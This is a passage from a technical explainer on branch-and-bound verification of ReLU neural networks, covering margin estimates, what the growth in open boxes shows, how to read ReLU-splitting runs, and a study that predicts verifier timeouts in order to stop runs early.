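The early rows look alike, although the first run ends in the next round and the second never ends. If the error halves each round, as the theory of bisection predicts near a kink, then twice the newest bound minus the previous one estimates the margin. After round 4, this estimate is about 0.01 for the first run and 0 for the second. The estimate is useful only once each rise in the bound is about half the previous rise.

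If the estimate stays at zero and the attack values also approach zero, the margin is probably zero, though no finite record can prove it. With a margin of a billionth, the same search would end only in the 30th round. An attack value of exactly zero refutes f > 0. If the property is f ≥ 0, it shows that the margin can't be positive, so bisection may never finish.

### What the open boxes have in common

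The growth in the number of open boxes shows what kind of set they surround. If the set has dimension k, the number grows by a factor of about 2ᵏ each round. In the earlier example with four inputs, the diagonal kink passes through 65,504 cubes of side 1/16, 524,224 of side 1/32 and 4,194,176 of side 1/64. The number grows by a factor of about eight, or 2³, so the cubes lie along a three-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional region, which suggests a kink.

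The list of unstable units can confirm this. If the same few units are unstable in every box along the surface, the verifier should fix their phases.

A constant number of open boxes suggests that boxes stay open only around a single point, such as the equilibrium of a controlled system. Growth by a factor of 2ᵈ means that boxes stay open throughout part of the region, usually because the bounds are too loose. A tighter bounding method may then help more than further splits.

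The user can also forecast the remaining running time from the growth rate. Suppose the last round took an hour with four inputs, the open boxes lie along a kink, and the margin estimate implies three more rounds. Those rounds will take roughly 8, 64 and 512 hours, or 24 days in total. The search will end, but the user should probably change the method.

Other patterns have different causes:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Remedy |
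|---|---|---|
| Both values approach zero, and the gap halves each round | the margin is zero or tiny | split ReLUs and solve the leaves exactly; near an equilibrium, rescale the condition or cut out a small region; or accept a δ-complete answer |
| The bound stalls below zero while one side of the worst box stays long | the rule for choosing cuts ignores an input that affects the bound | cut the longest side at regular intervals |
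| The bound stalls below zero on boxes with fixed phases, although every side shrinks | the box contains no input with those phases | check feasibility |
| The margin estimate is clearly negative, but every tested value is positive | the verifier hasn't tested the right input | run the network at the midpoint of the worst box |
| Every unit in a piece is stable or fixed, but the bound is negative | the verifier doesn't solve the leaf exactly | minimise f with a linear program that includes the phase constraints |
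| The sides are only a few floating-point numbers long | rounding error is larger than the remaining margin | use exact arithmetic or report the query as undecided |

If the unresolved boxes have only a few unstable units left, the verifier can pass those boxes to a solver that splits ReLUs. But if the number of unstable units stays high as the boxes shrink, many kinks probably meet near the same point, and further bisection won't separate them.

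### Reading a ReLU-splitting run

When a verifier splits only ReLUs, it is useful to track how the lower bound changes with depth. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, measured this in search trees that α,β-CROWN built for five image classifiers. Depending on the network, 96.6% to 99.9% of splits left the bound at least as high as before. When the bound did fall, the next split raised it above its earlier value in 69.1% to 99.7% of cases. A single drop is therefore no reason to stop a run, but a bound that hardly rises over many splits is a worse sign.

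How fast the bound rises gives a rough estimate of the remaining work. If the bound is −2 and rises by 0.1 per split, the path needs about 20 more splits, and if every path below that node behaves the same way, the subtree has about a million leaves. Ren and colleagues use a similar forecast to speed up the search. Their tool predicts the depth at which a path will close, fixes several ReLUs at once to reach that depth, and then corrects the prediction. This reduced average running time by 17% to 30% on 500 queries.

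Their pseudocode for ordinary branch and bound reports that the property is false if every ReLU is fixed and the bound is still negative. This is correct only if the bound is exact. With plain bound propagation, such a leaf can still be undecided, and the program would wrongly report a violation for the earlier function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1].

### Predicting which runs will time out

Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, trained classifiers to predict whether a verifier would solve a query within 600 seconds. Every ten seconds, a classifier estimates the probability that the run will time out and stops the run if that probability exceeds a threshold.

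Some of the features that it uses stay fixed during the run:

- the lead of the correct class on the original image
- the first bounds from the verifier
- the smallest lead found by an attack
- the number of unstable ReLUs

Other features describe the search so far, such as the number of pieces, the share of pieces already proved, the current bounds and the depth of the tree. For verifiers that process pieces in batches on a graphics processor, the features also include the number of batches and how long the latest batch took.

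Kaulen and colleagues recorded complete runs of three verifiers (α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval) on up to 11 sets of image-classification queries, with 7,519 queries in all. They trained a separate random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, for each verifier, set and checkpoint. They then simulated early stopping on queries that were not in the classifier's training data.

With a threshold of 0.99, the method saved 64% of the running time on average and lost 41 of 13,348 answers (about 0.3%) across all verifiers and sets. It saved the most time where timeouts took up most of the running time. On one set of small photograph classifiers, α,β-CROWN's running time fell from 51.7 to 2.5 hours, and it solved 192 queries instead of 193. Its worst loss was ten of 979 answers, on a set with only one timeout, where the method's own classifier had almost no examples to learn from.

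A lower threshold saves more time but loses more answers. For α,β-CROWN on CIFAR-100, where the full runs took 24.7 hours and solved 361 queries, the results were:

| Threshold | Hours used | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 1 |

These savings don't include the full-length runs needed to train the classifiers, so the method suits a user with hundreds of similar queries better than one with a single hard query.

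The features describing the search tree were the most useful overall. The initial bounds and the attack result mattered mainly at the early checkpoints, or when α,β-CROWN used a mixed-integer solver. The number of unstable ReLUs, which limits the depth of the tree in the termination proof, had little influence on the predictions. Kaulen and colleagues suggest this is because 600 seconds was too short to explore the complete tree.

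They also tried to predict the exact running time from the first ten seconds, but the results varied too much between sets to be useful. A predicted timeout means that the query is unlikely to finish within ten minutes, but it doesn't indicate how much longer the query would need.
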